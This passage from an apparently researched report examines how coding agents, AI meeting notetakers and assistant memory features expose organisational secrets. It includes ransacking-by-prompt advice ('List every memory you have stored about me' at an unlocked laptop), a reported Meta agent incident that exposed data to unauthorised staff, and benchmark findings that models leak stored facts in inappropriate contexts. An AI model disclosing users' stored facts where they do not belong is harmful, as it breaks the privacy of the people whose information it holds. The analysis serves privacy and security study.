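The training method from the earlier examples is unusually exposed to coding agents because its owners build the agents and use them constantly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers all kinds of code, much of which may reveal nothing about training. But the same essay describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude found the cause in about two hours by examining the running jobs and changing one setting at a time. It could hardly have done this without seeing some of how Anthropic trains its models.

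Suppose a training method consists of 100 choices, such as which texts to discard and how quickly to adjust the model's parameters at each stage. Suppose 70 of these are in code, settings or experiment logs, agents can access 80 percent of those 70, and agents have read 90 percent of the accessible ones in at least one session. Then 100 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50, have been in some session's context window. In a single session, an agent fixing one bug may read three or four of them, while an agent writing a guide to the training system for new staff could read most of the 50.

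A laboratory can limit agents' access to source code by giving each team only the code it needs. An agent started by a product engineer would then be unable to open the training code. Like permission trimming, this limits each session much more than all sessions together, because the training team also uses agents, and those need the training code. Debugging also pushes laboratories to grant wide access, since nobody knows in advance where the fault is. Laboratories mostly don't disclose how strictly they separate their teams.

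Agents can also accidentally weaken internal limits on who can see information. Landymore reports in *Panic Stations* that an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyze a colleague's technical question, and the incident that followed exposed sensitive data to people who weren't authorized to see it. The organizations whose screenshots Glow Labs found in public also included a frontier AI laboratory, but the researchers didn't name it or say what its screenshots showed.

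Reading all the code might not be enough for an AI assistant to explain why the method works. The code may set a value to 0.3 without recording that 0.2 and 0.4 failed, or that the team chose 0.3 for a reason that no longer holds. Experiment logs record some of this, but not the researchers' tacit knowledge. Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

The gap may be narrowing. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. The best model's suggestion beat the human's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments where the human had done poorly, and another Claude model judged the answers, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

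If a rival copies a laboratory's code without understanding it, how well the laboratory is protected depends on what the rival wants to do with the code. With the same data and similar hardware, the rival could run a copied training program without knowing why each setting was chosen. It would need to know why to adapt the program to different chips or a much larger model, where the old settings may fail.

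## How meeting transcription turns speech into searchable records

Even if a laboratory's code doesn't record why the team chose a setting, somebody probably gave the reason in a meeting. Until recently, most such remarks lasted only as long as people remembered them. AI notetakers now preserve many of them by recording, transcribing and summarizing meetings. This raises r, the fraction of secrets on record.

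### From microphone to search index

Suppose five people meet by video to discuss the merger, and the banker says, "I would go to forty dollars a share."

The notetaker first has to capture the sound. Some tools send a bot that joins the call as a visible participant, while others take the sound from one person's computer. Barry's *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?* reports that Salesforce's Slackbot does the latter through the Slack program already running, so no extra name appears on the call. Some tools may capture more than speech. Mondaq's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* reports that people suing Otter.ai, which makes a popular notetaker, accuse it of taking screenshots. A screenshot would record a price shown on a slide even if nobody read it aloud.

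Speech recognition turns the sound into words, and diarization assigns the words to speakers, at first labeled only "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". A tool can add names by using the accounts on the call or by comparing each voice with stored voiceprints, which are sets of numbers that describe how particular people sound. With a voiceprint, the tool can also recognize the same person in later meetings.

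A language model then writes the summary. Slackbot separates decisions and tasks from general conversation, so it might list the banker's forty dollars as a decision or leave it out. When the call ends, Slackbot posts the summary in a Slack channel and passes the results to Salesforce's customer database.

At this step, the remark reaches people who were absent. If the channel has 60 members and the summary includes the figure, all 60 can read what five people heard, without anyone changing a permission. Other assistants can also find the remark once the summary or transcript is in a place they search. For example, Claude's Microsoft 365 connector covers meeting transcripts, and EFF notes that people can connect Claude Code to a note-taking app such as Notion. Slack keeps data from paid accounts indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit.

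The notetaker's vendor may receive a remark before the meeting ends. Otter's bot sends its data to the company during the conversation, according to Justin Brewer's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), which began his lawsuit against Otter.

### How accurate the record is

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words people actually spoke. A stricter version also requires the system to credit each word to the right speaker within a meeting. The strictest requires it to label each person consistently across many meetings.

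Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, measured all three on 129 English office meetings, about 13 hours in total, with three to seven people in each. Every system received a single recording from a microphone in the room, and people talked over one another in about 30 percent of the speech. These are the results for four commercial transcription systems without added noise:

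| System | Word error rate | With speakers, per meeting | With speakers, across meetings | Identities found for 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 30% | 34% | 36% | 14–16 |
| AssemblyAI | 32% | 37% | 48% | 14 |
| Deepgram | 32% | 55% | 59% | 26 |
| OpenAI | 39% | 47% | 61% | 71 |

OpenAI's word error rate comes from a separate transcription service, and all four systems relied on another company's voiceprints to recognize people across meetings. Deepgram transcribed words about as accurately as AssemblyAI but was much worse at assigning them to speakers. The study's diarization components, which identify who spoke when, had error rates of 18 to 44 percent of speaking time, counting missed speech, false detections and confused speakers. That range includes some components not in the table. With background noise, Deepgram's word error rate rose to 50 percent and ElevenLabs's to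 36 percent.

This work comes from Foyer, which makes ThyVoice, one of the other systems in the test. ThyVoice had the lowest cross-meeting error of the commercial systems, at 35 percent. An academic system, SE-DiCoW, did better, but its training data included recordings from the same collection as the test.

These error rates probably overstate the problem for many ordinary calls. When two people speak at once, a system can be marked down for writing their sentences in a different order. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two research competitions, suggests that such measures may overstate the errors users notice, since people often want a good summary rather than a perfect transcript. Distance from the microphone may also matter less than the conversation. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), which used 100 sentences with one speaker each, a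 distant microphone in a quiet room added less than three percentage points to the error rate for several current systems, and at most ten for any system. On a video call, the platform may also be able to identify whose microphone each voice came from.

However, a transcript with a low average error rate can still get the most important sentence wrong. Suppose the merger meeting runs to 1,000 words and the tool transcribes every one correctly, but credits the banker's eight-word sentence to the chief executive. The ordinary word error rate is zero. The rate that also counts speaker errors is only 1.6 percent, because the eight words are counted once as missing from the banker's part and again as extra in the chief executive's, for a total of 16 errors in 1,000 words. But if someone later asks an assistant how much the chief executive would pay, it may answer forty dollars, although she never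 named a price. Vispute and colleagues warn that errors like this can attach a decision to the wrong person, though they did not measure how often that happens.

A single missing word can do similar damage. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that losing a filler word matters little, while losing a negation can change the meaning. If "we would not pay forty" becomes "we would pay forty", the record gets the secret wrong and could mislead both a colleague and a rival who stole it.

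Transcription errors do not reliably protect a secret. If a tool has a 70 percent chance of getting a price right each time, and people mention the price three times, the chance that it gets all three wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 percent, if the errors are independent. The reader might still have to work out which of several prices is correct.

### How many meetings have a notetaker

Otter claimed in March 2025 that it had more than 25 million users worldwide. The figure does not show how many of them used the notetaker, how often they used it, or how many other people were at those meetings.

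Surveys of workers are more useful here, but the best available one has weaknesses. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* reports on a July 2026 survey of 500 employed American adults. About 33 percent said a notetaker had been present in their work meetings, and another 22 percent did not know whether one had recorded them. Of the 167 who had been in a meeting with one, only 35 percent said they were always asked for permission first. A law firm commissioned the survey, and KRDO, which carried the same story, says the respondents came from an online panel, so they may not be typical of workers. The 33 percent is also a share of workers, not meetings, so it does not measure how often notetakers are used.

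Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed a more representative sample of 1,106 employed Americans in the same month, but asked a different question. About 5 percent said AI now did most or all of some record-keeping that they or their team used to give to another person. That figure would leave out most AI notetakers, since few meetings had a human stenographer to replace.

### One participant's tool records everyone

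Every participant's computer receives everyone's voice, so one person's notetaker can record the whole meeting. In February 2025, Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting where another participant was using Otter's notetaker. He sued Otter that August.

Brewer alleges that the notetaker asks the host for consent if the host has no Otter account, but asks nobody else. If the host has an account and has linked it to the meeting software, the notetaker may join without asking anyone. Otter can notify participants before a meeting, but this setting is off by default. Brewer also objects that Otter trains its models on recordings and transcripts, and that its privacy policy leaves it to account holders to get permission from other participants. He contrasts Otter with a competitor, Read.ai, which lets any participant stop the recording.

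The case is now a consolidated action with seven plaintiffs. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee let the main claims proceed under federal and California wiretapping law and the Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The ruling decides only whether the allegations are sufficient for the case to continue, not whether Otter broke the law, as National Law Review's *When AI Takes Notes* points out.

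Otter argued that its notetaker was an invited participant and just the host's recording tool. National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?* explains that the judge rejected this because, on the plaintiffs' account, Otter keeps the conversations and uses them to improve its own products. A vendor that only transcribed a meeting and handed over the result would have a better defence. The defence therefore depends largely on what the vendor does with the recording, but that may matter less to a merger team than the existence of a recording.

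Brewer's claims for invasion of privacy failed, at least for now, because he had called his conversation private or sensitive without describing its substance. Another plaintiff succeeded by describing a call with a medical professional about his health. Anyone with a valuable secret may therefore have to reveal something about it in a public court filing in order to complain that a notetaker recorded it.

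Consent is a bigger problem with tools that don't appear on the call. In July 2026, a plaintiff sued Granola, whose notetaker captures sound from the user's own computer. The plaintiff's theory, as Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, is that people can't consent to a notetaker they don't know about. Granola offers notices, but the customer has to switch them on. Federal law generally allows recording when one party consents, so the plaintiff relies on an exception for recordings made to commit a separate crime or civil wrong.

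Courts have dismissed some of these claims. In July 2026, a court dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs alleged that Gemini could reach sensitive information but did not identify any that it had actually read. They have since amended the complaint. In October, another judge dismissed claims that Google had trained AI on calls to Home Depot's customer service (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls*).

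### Whether people speak differently

If people become more guarded when a notetaker is present, transcription will record less than the number of transcripts suggests. The best evidence predates AI notetakers and comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. The committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and its members believed that staff erased the tapes. In October 1993 they learned that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and to publish later ones after a five-year delay.

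*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare what members said before and after the discovery. Meetings became less interactive and more scripted, and members used more numbers. Since the economy had changed too, the paper also compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to build. In the interest-rate debate, the newcomers interjected less and used less dissenting language. But they also seem to have prepared more, and their remarks had more influence on what colleagues discussed. The paper concludes that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

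Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had predicted that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The voting record fits his fear better than the influence measure does. According to Calomiris (2020), the Fed's governors cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, but only four of these came after 1993. Calomiris thinks the governors increasingly settled embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The decline could have other causes, and votes don't directly measure what people say before voting.

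Unlike the committee's tapes, an office transcript may never reach the public, but the speaker's manager could read it the same afternoon. It is unclear whether people are more careful when the public might eventually read their words or when their manager might read them that day.

Studies of newer tools are small. In *AnchorNote* (2026), an augmented-reality system immediately turned participants' speech into visible notes, and several felt they had to finish an idea in their heads before saying it. In *I, Robot?* (2025), the author logged their own speech for seven months and noticed growing self-censorship. *AutoMeet* (2025) surveyed people in automotive engineering, and most of the 41 respondents said they would accept recording if the system deleted the recording after processing. When asked for reasons against recording, 12 people mentioned confidential or personal information, and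 four said that it inhibits open discussion or creative ideas.

Read AI, a notetaker company, reports a more positive result in *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026). The figure compares how much women and men spoke, relative to their numbers, in meetings where AI was present, so it does not by itself show that AI changed how anyone spoke.

None of these studies compares similar office meetings with and without a notetaker, so the size of the effect is still unknown. Some people may also try to influence the record. Barry quotes an executive who describes workers dropping keywords into conversation so that the summary will include them, and Schneier on Security's *AI Summarization Optimization* predicts that organizations will start looking for such tricks. If people speak for the record in this way, transcripts may reveal less of what they think.

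### Bans and official tools

Corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites the New York Times. beSpacific's *All Those A.I. Note Takers?* (2026), a summary of an earlier Times article, gives two reasons. The other side in a lawsuit may be able to demand the transcript. Sharing the conversation with an AI bot may also void attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential.

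People can remove a transcription bot from a meeting only if they can see it. A tool like Granola could still be running unseen on one participant's laptop, so a ban has to cover participants' own software and relies on them to obey it. In Germany and France, an employer may also break labour rules if it introduces transcription without consulting the works council, which represents employees.

A board can choose which parts of its meetings to record. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026) advises making recording optional in highly sensitive sessions, partly because recording can make people less spontaneous, especially when they are not speaking their first language. Directors could use the notetaker for routine business and switch it off before discussing a merger, but someone has to remember to do so.

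Governments also build their own tools, such as the UK government's Minute, which transcribes officials' meetings and drafts the minutes. Such a tool can keep what officials say from a commercial notetaker company and so avoid the reuse at issue in the Otter case. But it lowers r only if officials delete the transcript once they have approved the minutes.

### What survives besides the minutes

Minutes might record that the board approved an offer of $36 a share. A transcript could also show that two directors would have paid $40 and that the finance chief doubted the company could borrow enough. A rival bidder would learn much more from those remarks than from the decision, which the company will soon announce anyway. Transcripts also keep jokes and statements that the speaker corrected a moment later, and a reader may take either seriously.

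Transcription changes r most for secrets that people discuss but don't write down. The merger plan had an assumed r of 0.9, so perfect transcription could raise F, the fraction that ends up with a single knower, by only about 11 percent. The minister's negotiating limit might start with an r of 0.1, and transcription wouldn't change that if the minister never said the limit aloud. But if the minister discussed it with advisers while a notetaker was running, r could rise to 0.5, which would make F five times as large if the other fractions stayed the same.

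A training team's transcripts could similarly preserve reasons that are missing from its code, though not the engineers' tacit knowledge.

How much of a meeting stays on record depends on whether the organization keeps the transcript or only the summary. Roi Carmel, who runs a meeting-software company, told Barry that a summary may describe a team as aligned while leaving out the person who disagreed but chose not to argue. A transcript would preserve a spoken objection, but neither record would show much about a colleague who reluctantly stayed silent.

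## What assistants remember about individual users

The difference between a full transcript and a summary also matters for an assistant's own conversations. A model retains nothing from a chat when the session ends, but the software around it can store information about the user as text and put some of that text into the context window of later sessions. Information kept and reused this way is called persistent memory. Of the five fractions, it mainly affects k, the share of the secrets read that are kept in some store.

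### How assistants carry a fact from one chat to the next

Suppose a banker types, "The Larkfield deal now closes on 3 June. Draft a note to the lawyers." The simplest way to keep the date is a list of saved facts:

1. During the chat, the model writes a short note, such as "User is working on the Larkfield deal, which closes on 3 June". The banker may have asked for this, or the model may have picked the fact out as useful.
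2. The software stores the note separately from the chat.
3. In a later session, the software adds the note to the context window if it seems relevant.

ChatGPT stores its notes about a user separately from the chats they came from, so deleting one leaves the other. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want to remove a fact to delete the note, the chat where they first mentioned the fact, and any copies in files, archived chats and connected apps. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted note for another 30 days.

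A summary covers many chats at once. An older version of Claude's memory, which some business customers still have, summarizes a user's chats every 24 hours and adds the summary to each new chat outside a project (a separate workspace for related chats). The summary might mention that the banker works on acquisitions but leave out the date. ChatGPT's newer memory also keeps a broad summary, which it updates continually.

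Deleting something from a summary is harder, since one sentence may draw on a dozen chats. Claude's older memory removes a deleted chat's information from the summary within a day. Claude's current memory saves individual topics while the user is chatting, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these topics stay when the user deletes the chat they came from. A user who learned on the older version that deleting the chat was enough would now leave the information in memory. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes a fact less likely to come up but doesn't delete its source. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats either, and if the user turns it back on, ChatGPT may extract the same facts from them.

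Searching past chats loses much less than summarizing them, because the assistant works from the original text. If the banker asks in May when Larkfield closes, the software searches her old chats, much as Copilot searches a company's files, and gives the model the passages it finds. Claude shows each search as a step in the conversation. Gemini users can ask about old chats by topic or period, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Deleting a chat removes it from later searches.

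An assistant can also learn about its user from connected accounts. Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, calendar, files, photos, searches and YouTube history. It launched in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States, and 9to5Google reported that it reached free accounts in March. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini looks for the trip in recent emails, checks past restaurant reservations, and may also use photos and earlier chats. One person's emails and photos often exceed the million tokens (pieces of words) that the model can take in at once by orders of magnitude, so the software has to select what to give the model.

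With this design, the assistant can get the closing date from a lawyer's email to the banker, even if she never mentions it. She may not even have to ask, since Google's Daily Brief summarizes mail, calendar entries and chats every day. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) date the feature to May.

Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini learned this way to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. If they do only one of these, Gemini may find the fact again in an old chat or in the app. If the fact came from an email, deleting that email may not change Gemini's answers until days later, which suggests that Gemini relies in the meantime on a copy of the email or something derived from it.

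### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

All three assistants now combine several of these methods, but they differ in what they leave out and in what a deletion achieves:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps for later chats | Saved facts, or a summary that it updates continually | A list of topics, saved during chats | Instructions from the user and insights drawn from past chats |
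| Use of old chats | When they are likely to improve an answer | By search, on paid plans | By topic or period, or to personalize an answer |
| Health and similar subjects | May enter memory if the user mentions them | Stay out of memory unless the user opts in | Gemini may use them to personalize answers |
| Effect of deleting a chat | Separate saved facts remain | Topics saved from it remain | Gemini stops using it to personalize answers |
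| Chats that create no memory | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats, which Google keeps for 72 hours |

Many people will have an assistant's memory turned on without having chosen it. Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts but off for business teams, and Google announced in *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* that Gemini's would be on by default for all users in Canada. Google leaves the connections to Gmail and other apps off until the user turns them on.

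Gemini deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Human reviewers read some chats to improve the service. Google keeps these chats for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals.

Claude's exclusions are the most detailed. By default, it doesn't save information about topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics to memory. Even at the user's request, it won't save government identity numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status. But these rules apply only to memory, not to the chat history. On a paid plan, a conversation about an illness remains in the history, where a later search can presumably find it. If the user turns memory off for a single chat, Anthropic says that Claude saves nothing from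 it to memory but can still find it when searching. An incognito chat is neither saved to memory nor searchable by Claude, although a company that pays for the account can export it.

Memory now also extends from conversations to agents' work. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that chats and Cowork, Claude's tool for longer tasks, would share one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud. If the banker plans a conference in a chat, Cowork can use the headcount and the speakers when it prepares the budget. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* reports that no setting separates the two memories on one account while memory is on.

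### How reliably assistants recall and update facts

An assistant can store a fact and later fail to find it, or find an outdated version. LongMemEval, a 2024 benchmark, uses questions about long chat histories to test whether assistants can find a fact, combine facts from several chats, place events in time, prefer a new fact to the one it replaced, and decline to answer when the user never supplied the fact.

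Google's list of known faults in Personal Intelligence, given by Venkatachary, includes many of the same problems. When asked to summarize last month, Gemini may retrieve only a fraction of what the user did. It may treat a future application deadline as past, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. It can infer from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user likes the music, when the tickets were a present for a brother. Corrections can fail too, so a user who says she doesn't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Google gives no rates for these errors, and the list dates from the launch of a test version, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does today.

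Failures to update matter most for secrets that change. If the price of a merger goes from $36 to $38 a share, an assistant that finds only the earlier chat will give the wrong price, even though its source is genuine. These errors limit a person much less than they limit the assistant, because somebody who opened the banker's old chats could read both prices and see which was later.

### Facts that turn up in the wrong place

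An assistant with perfect recall can still damage secrecy by using a fact where it doesn't belong. Researchers often analyze this through contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the people, purpose and norms involved. For example, a patient's diagnosis belongs in a letter to a specialist but not in one to a landlord.

CIMemories, a benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), applies this idea to persistent memory. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model gets a memory bank of facts about an invented person and must do tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. The benchmark labels each fact as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task. For example, a loan application shouldn't include the person's medical history. Leading models broke these norms for up to 69 percent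 of the facts, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

The 69 percent figure is the highest among the models tested. It is a share of facts, so it does not mean that 69 percent of the letters contained a leak. The people are also invented, and a real assistant may supply fewer stored facts for a given task. Even so, a test can detect this problem only if the model has stored facts that it should not share, such as a diagnosis from last spring that does not belong in this autumn's letter to the landlord.

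*Privacy Collapse* also used CIMemories to test models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Models fine-tuned to be more helpful became worse at identifying which stored facts a task needed, so one might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. None of the training examples had to be malicious, so a company that adapts a model for its own staff could make it more likely to reveal private facts without noticing.

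### A year of an aide's chats

Suppose an aide to a trade minister uses one assistant from January to December, through a personal account with memory on. The minister is negotiating with another country over its tariff on her country's steel. The aide asks for help with drafts, travel, his health and his family. By December, his history contains facts that he stated outright, and somebody who read it could try to infer others:

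| Subject | Stated in the chats | Open to inference only |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | In early March, he pastes in a briefing note to shorten. It says the minister will accept a tariff of up to 8 percent. | Whether 8 percent is still her limit in June |
| Travel | He compares flights and hotels in Geneva for the minister from 14 to 17 June. Her public schedule starts on the 16th. | Whether she will hold private talks on the first two days |
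| Health | He asks about the side effects of an antidepressant he has started taking. | Whether he is likely to resign |
| Family | He is separating from his wife and owes school fees. | Whether he would take money from a foreign government |

Someone with access to the account can learn the minister's limit from this history by asking the assistant what tariff she would accept. The assistant can answer by finding the briefing note, without any reasoning.

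The private talks are different. Say that a reader starts with a 10 percent chance that they are planned. If they are, there is an 80 percent chance that the minister arrives two days early, and if they aren't, there is a 20 percent chance, since ministers also take holidays. By Bayes' rule, the probability of private talks after seeing the hotel dates is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

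On these assumed numbers, even a perfect reasoner should still think the talks are probably not happening. But a year's history can supply more evidence. Suppose the aide also asked in May what to serve the other country's chief negotiator on 15 June, and that the chance of such a request is 50 percent if private talks are planned and 2 percent if not. If the two clues are otherwise independent, the probability of talks rises to about 92 percent. The hotel dates and the menu came up in different chats, but persistent memory lets one session use both.

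How much an assistant retains until December depends on its design. A summary might include only that the aide works for a minister and travels to Geneva, but Gemini's default setting would still keep the March chat in his history. If he had set chats to delete after three months, this one would have disappeared in early June, before the minister flew.

Filters for sensitive subjects would do little to protect the minister, because they were designed around individual privacy and a state secret can have little to do with any individual. Claude's filters would keep the aide's antidepressant out of memory by default. But Anthropic says Claude does remember project details and ongoing work, and a negotiating limit looks like ongoing work, unless Claude classifies it as politics.

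The aide may also reveal the limit himself if the assistant includes it in a letter it helps him draft. Suppose he drafts 400 letters a year to people outside the ministry, and each draft has a 1 in 500 chance of containing a stored fact that shouldn't be there. The chance that at least one draft contains such a fact is 1 − 0.998^400, or about 55 percent. If he catches nine out of ten of these drafts before sending, the chance that at least one goes out falls to about 8 percent. If an agent sends the letters without showing him, the chance stays at about 55 percent.

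The ministry's assistant may well store less than an aide's personal one. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude's memory to organizations with public-sector agreements, and Google launched Personal Intelligence only for personal accounts. But if the aide has to repeat the background to the official assistant every morning and doesn't have to with his own, he has a reason to use his own for work.

### Whether one account is a real limit

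All this concerns a single account, so a colleague who opens the same assistant gets nothing from the aide's chats. Summaries also lose detail. The aide can keep a subject out of memory by using a temporary chat, or set ChatGPT to confine what it remembers about the talks to one project. These controls work reasonably well for a person who knows in advance which remark will matter, but the aide was only shortening a document and may not have known.

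The loss of detail is a weaker limit than it seems, because most users keep their chats as well as the summary. If the summary preserves 10 percent of the secrets an assistant has read and the chat history preserves nearly all of them, k is close to 1 until the user deletes the history or it expires. Even if the user never looks at old chats, the assistant can search them, an intruder could read them and, in some circumstances, a court could obtain them.

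The number of accounts also offers little protection when only a few people hold the important facts. In a ministry of 5,000 people where six know the negotiating limit, a foreign intelligence service would pick out the aide by his job title rather than choose an account at random, which would give it a 0.12 percent chance of reaching one of the six. His history may contain most of what it wants to know about this negotiation.

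A digest of that history can be quick to get. Anthropic recommends that users switching from a rival assistant give the old one a prompt that begins by asking it to "List every memory you have stored about me". Anyone with a minute at the aide's unlocked laptop could type the same thing. In March 2026, Google added a feature that lets users import whole archives of chats from other assistants into Gemini. If the aide moves his year of chats this way, two companies will hold copies, and deleting one copy will leave the other.

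Memory also lets an agent do more within a session. By searching past chats, an agent working in the aide's account in December could bring together the briefing note from March, the menu from May and the hotel dates from June, even though nobody has combined different users' records.

The history still contains only what the aide typed, uploaded or connected. If the minister lowered her limit to 7 percent in a conversation in the car, his chats would still show 8. A rival who relied on them would hold out for a tariff she would refuse.

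## How much sensitive information passes through assistants

How many secrets assistants read in total depends on how many people do what the minister's aide did, and nobody has counted that directly. Providers know how many messages they receive but don't publish how many contain something confidential. Security firms count the confidential text that employees send, but each firm defines "confidential" differently and sells software to block such text. Other firms scan the records that an assistant can open. Surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to admit.

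### Messages to ChatGPT

The best figures on volume are in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of ChatGPT's consumer plans. In late June 2025, people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day on these plans, and about 27 percent of them, or 716 million, were probably for work. A year earlier, work messages were 47 percent of a much smaller total. By July 2025, 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each.

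The totals are exact counts, but the share of messages about work is an estimate. A language model classified a random sample of messages, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, and no human read them. The sample excluded accounts on business plans, deleted conversations and users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their chats. People who handle secrets carefully are more likely to delete chats or refuse training, so the sample may miss some of the messages that matter most here. Six of the seven authors work at OpenAI, which benefits from evidence that people find ChatGPT useful at work, although the falling work share they report does not favor the company.

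The study doesn't measure how much of the text was sensitive, but it suggests how secrets reach ChatGPT. Writing accounts for about 40 percent of work messages, and about two-thirds of writing messages ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied. If that two-thirds share also holds at work, about 190 million of the 716 million daily work messages ask ChatGPT to rework existing text (716 million × 0.4 × 2/3). The aide did this with his briefing note, but most of the text supplied this way is presumably harmless.

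These figures do not include business use. OpenAI has more than a million business customers, according to its report *The state of enterprise AI* (2025).

### What employees paste and upload

Several firms monitor what their customers' employees send to AI tools. Netskope detected users sending sensitive data to AI apps an average of 223 times a month per organization. Electronics Era reports that the average organization in Netskope's data sent about 18,000 prompts a month, which makes the sensitive share about 1.2 percent. Harmonic Security found sensitive information in 4.4 percent of a million prompts and 22 percent of 20,000 uploaded files, according to Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025). LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) puts the share at 6.48 percent of conversations, and Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) puts it at 39.7 percent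 of interactions.

| Firm | Whose use it monitored | What counts as sensitive | Sensitive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope | Millions of users worldwide, October 2024 to October 2025 | Regulated data, intellectual property, source code, passwords and keys | 1.2% of prompts |
| Harmonic Security | Workers at American and British companies, April to June 2025 | In an earlier study, mostly customer and employee data | 4.4% of prompts, 22% of files |
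| LayerX | Employees of companies on its platform | Personal, financial, and IT and security data | 6.5% of conversations |
| Cyberhaven | Hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies, in 2025 | Whatever each customer's own rules mark as sensitive | 39.7% of interactions |

The highest share is about 32 times the lowest, and much of the gap probably comes from differences in definitions and units. Cyberhaven counts copying and pasting as well as prompts, and its customers' rules for what is sensitive can be very broad. For example, if a company marks all its source code as sensitive, every function a programmer pastes in adds to the count. Cyberhaven had to leave out customers that mark everything as sensitive. Other companies' rules may miss a lot of sensitive data. Fortune (2026) reports that only 39 percent of companies in a survey by the security company Thales could fully classify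 their data.

LayerX counts conversations, which contain about five prompts on average. If a sensitive conversation typically has one sensitive prompt, LayerX's rate is about 1.3 percent of prompts, close to Netskope's. If people paste confidential text several times in such conversations, the rate is higher.

The share of prompts in which Harmonic finds sensitive data has fallen as its sample has grown. Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data* (2025) reported a rate of 8.5 percent across tens of thousands of prompts in 2024, about twice what Harmonic later found in a million prompts. Employees may have become more careful, or Harmonic's customers or method may have changed. Harmonic's announcement of the following quarter's results led with the sensitive share of uploaded files, which had risen from 22 to 26.4 percent.

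All four firms sell protection against the problem they measure, so they benefit from high figures. But their methods also miss some disclosures. Harmonic recorded its data through a browser extension, according to SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI has sensitive*. Such an extension would not capture what a coding agent sends from a command line or what an employee types on a private phone.

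Monitoring prompts can also miss sensitive data that an assistant retrieves on its own. In LayerX's data, 8.38 percent of ChatGPT conversations contain sensitive data, compared with 3.65 percent of Microsoft 365 Copilot conversations. LayerX suggests this may be because Copilot operates in a more controlled environment. Another possible explanation is that Copilot users don't need to paste confidential passages, because Copilot adds them after the user types a short question. If so, prompt monitoring would make the assistant with the widest access to company files look the safest.

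Outside Microsoft's software, assistants probably still receive more sensitive information through pasting and uploading than through connectors. LayerX found that only 0.16 percent of users had used a connector, though those users had 4.5 connectors on average.

The six-month update to Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) counts 38.1 million movements of data into and out of AI applications in June 2026, up from 21.2 million a year earlier. It doesn't give a new figure for the share that was sensitive.

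### Work on personal accounts

Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) says that 47 percent of enterprise AI conversations take place through personal identities rather than company accounts. The number comes from LayerX, which Akamai has bought, so the two companies' reports aren't independent evidence. Netskope also publishes 47 percent, but as the share of AI users who use personal AI apps.

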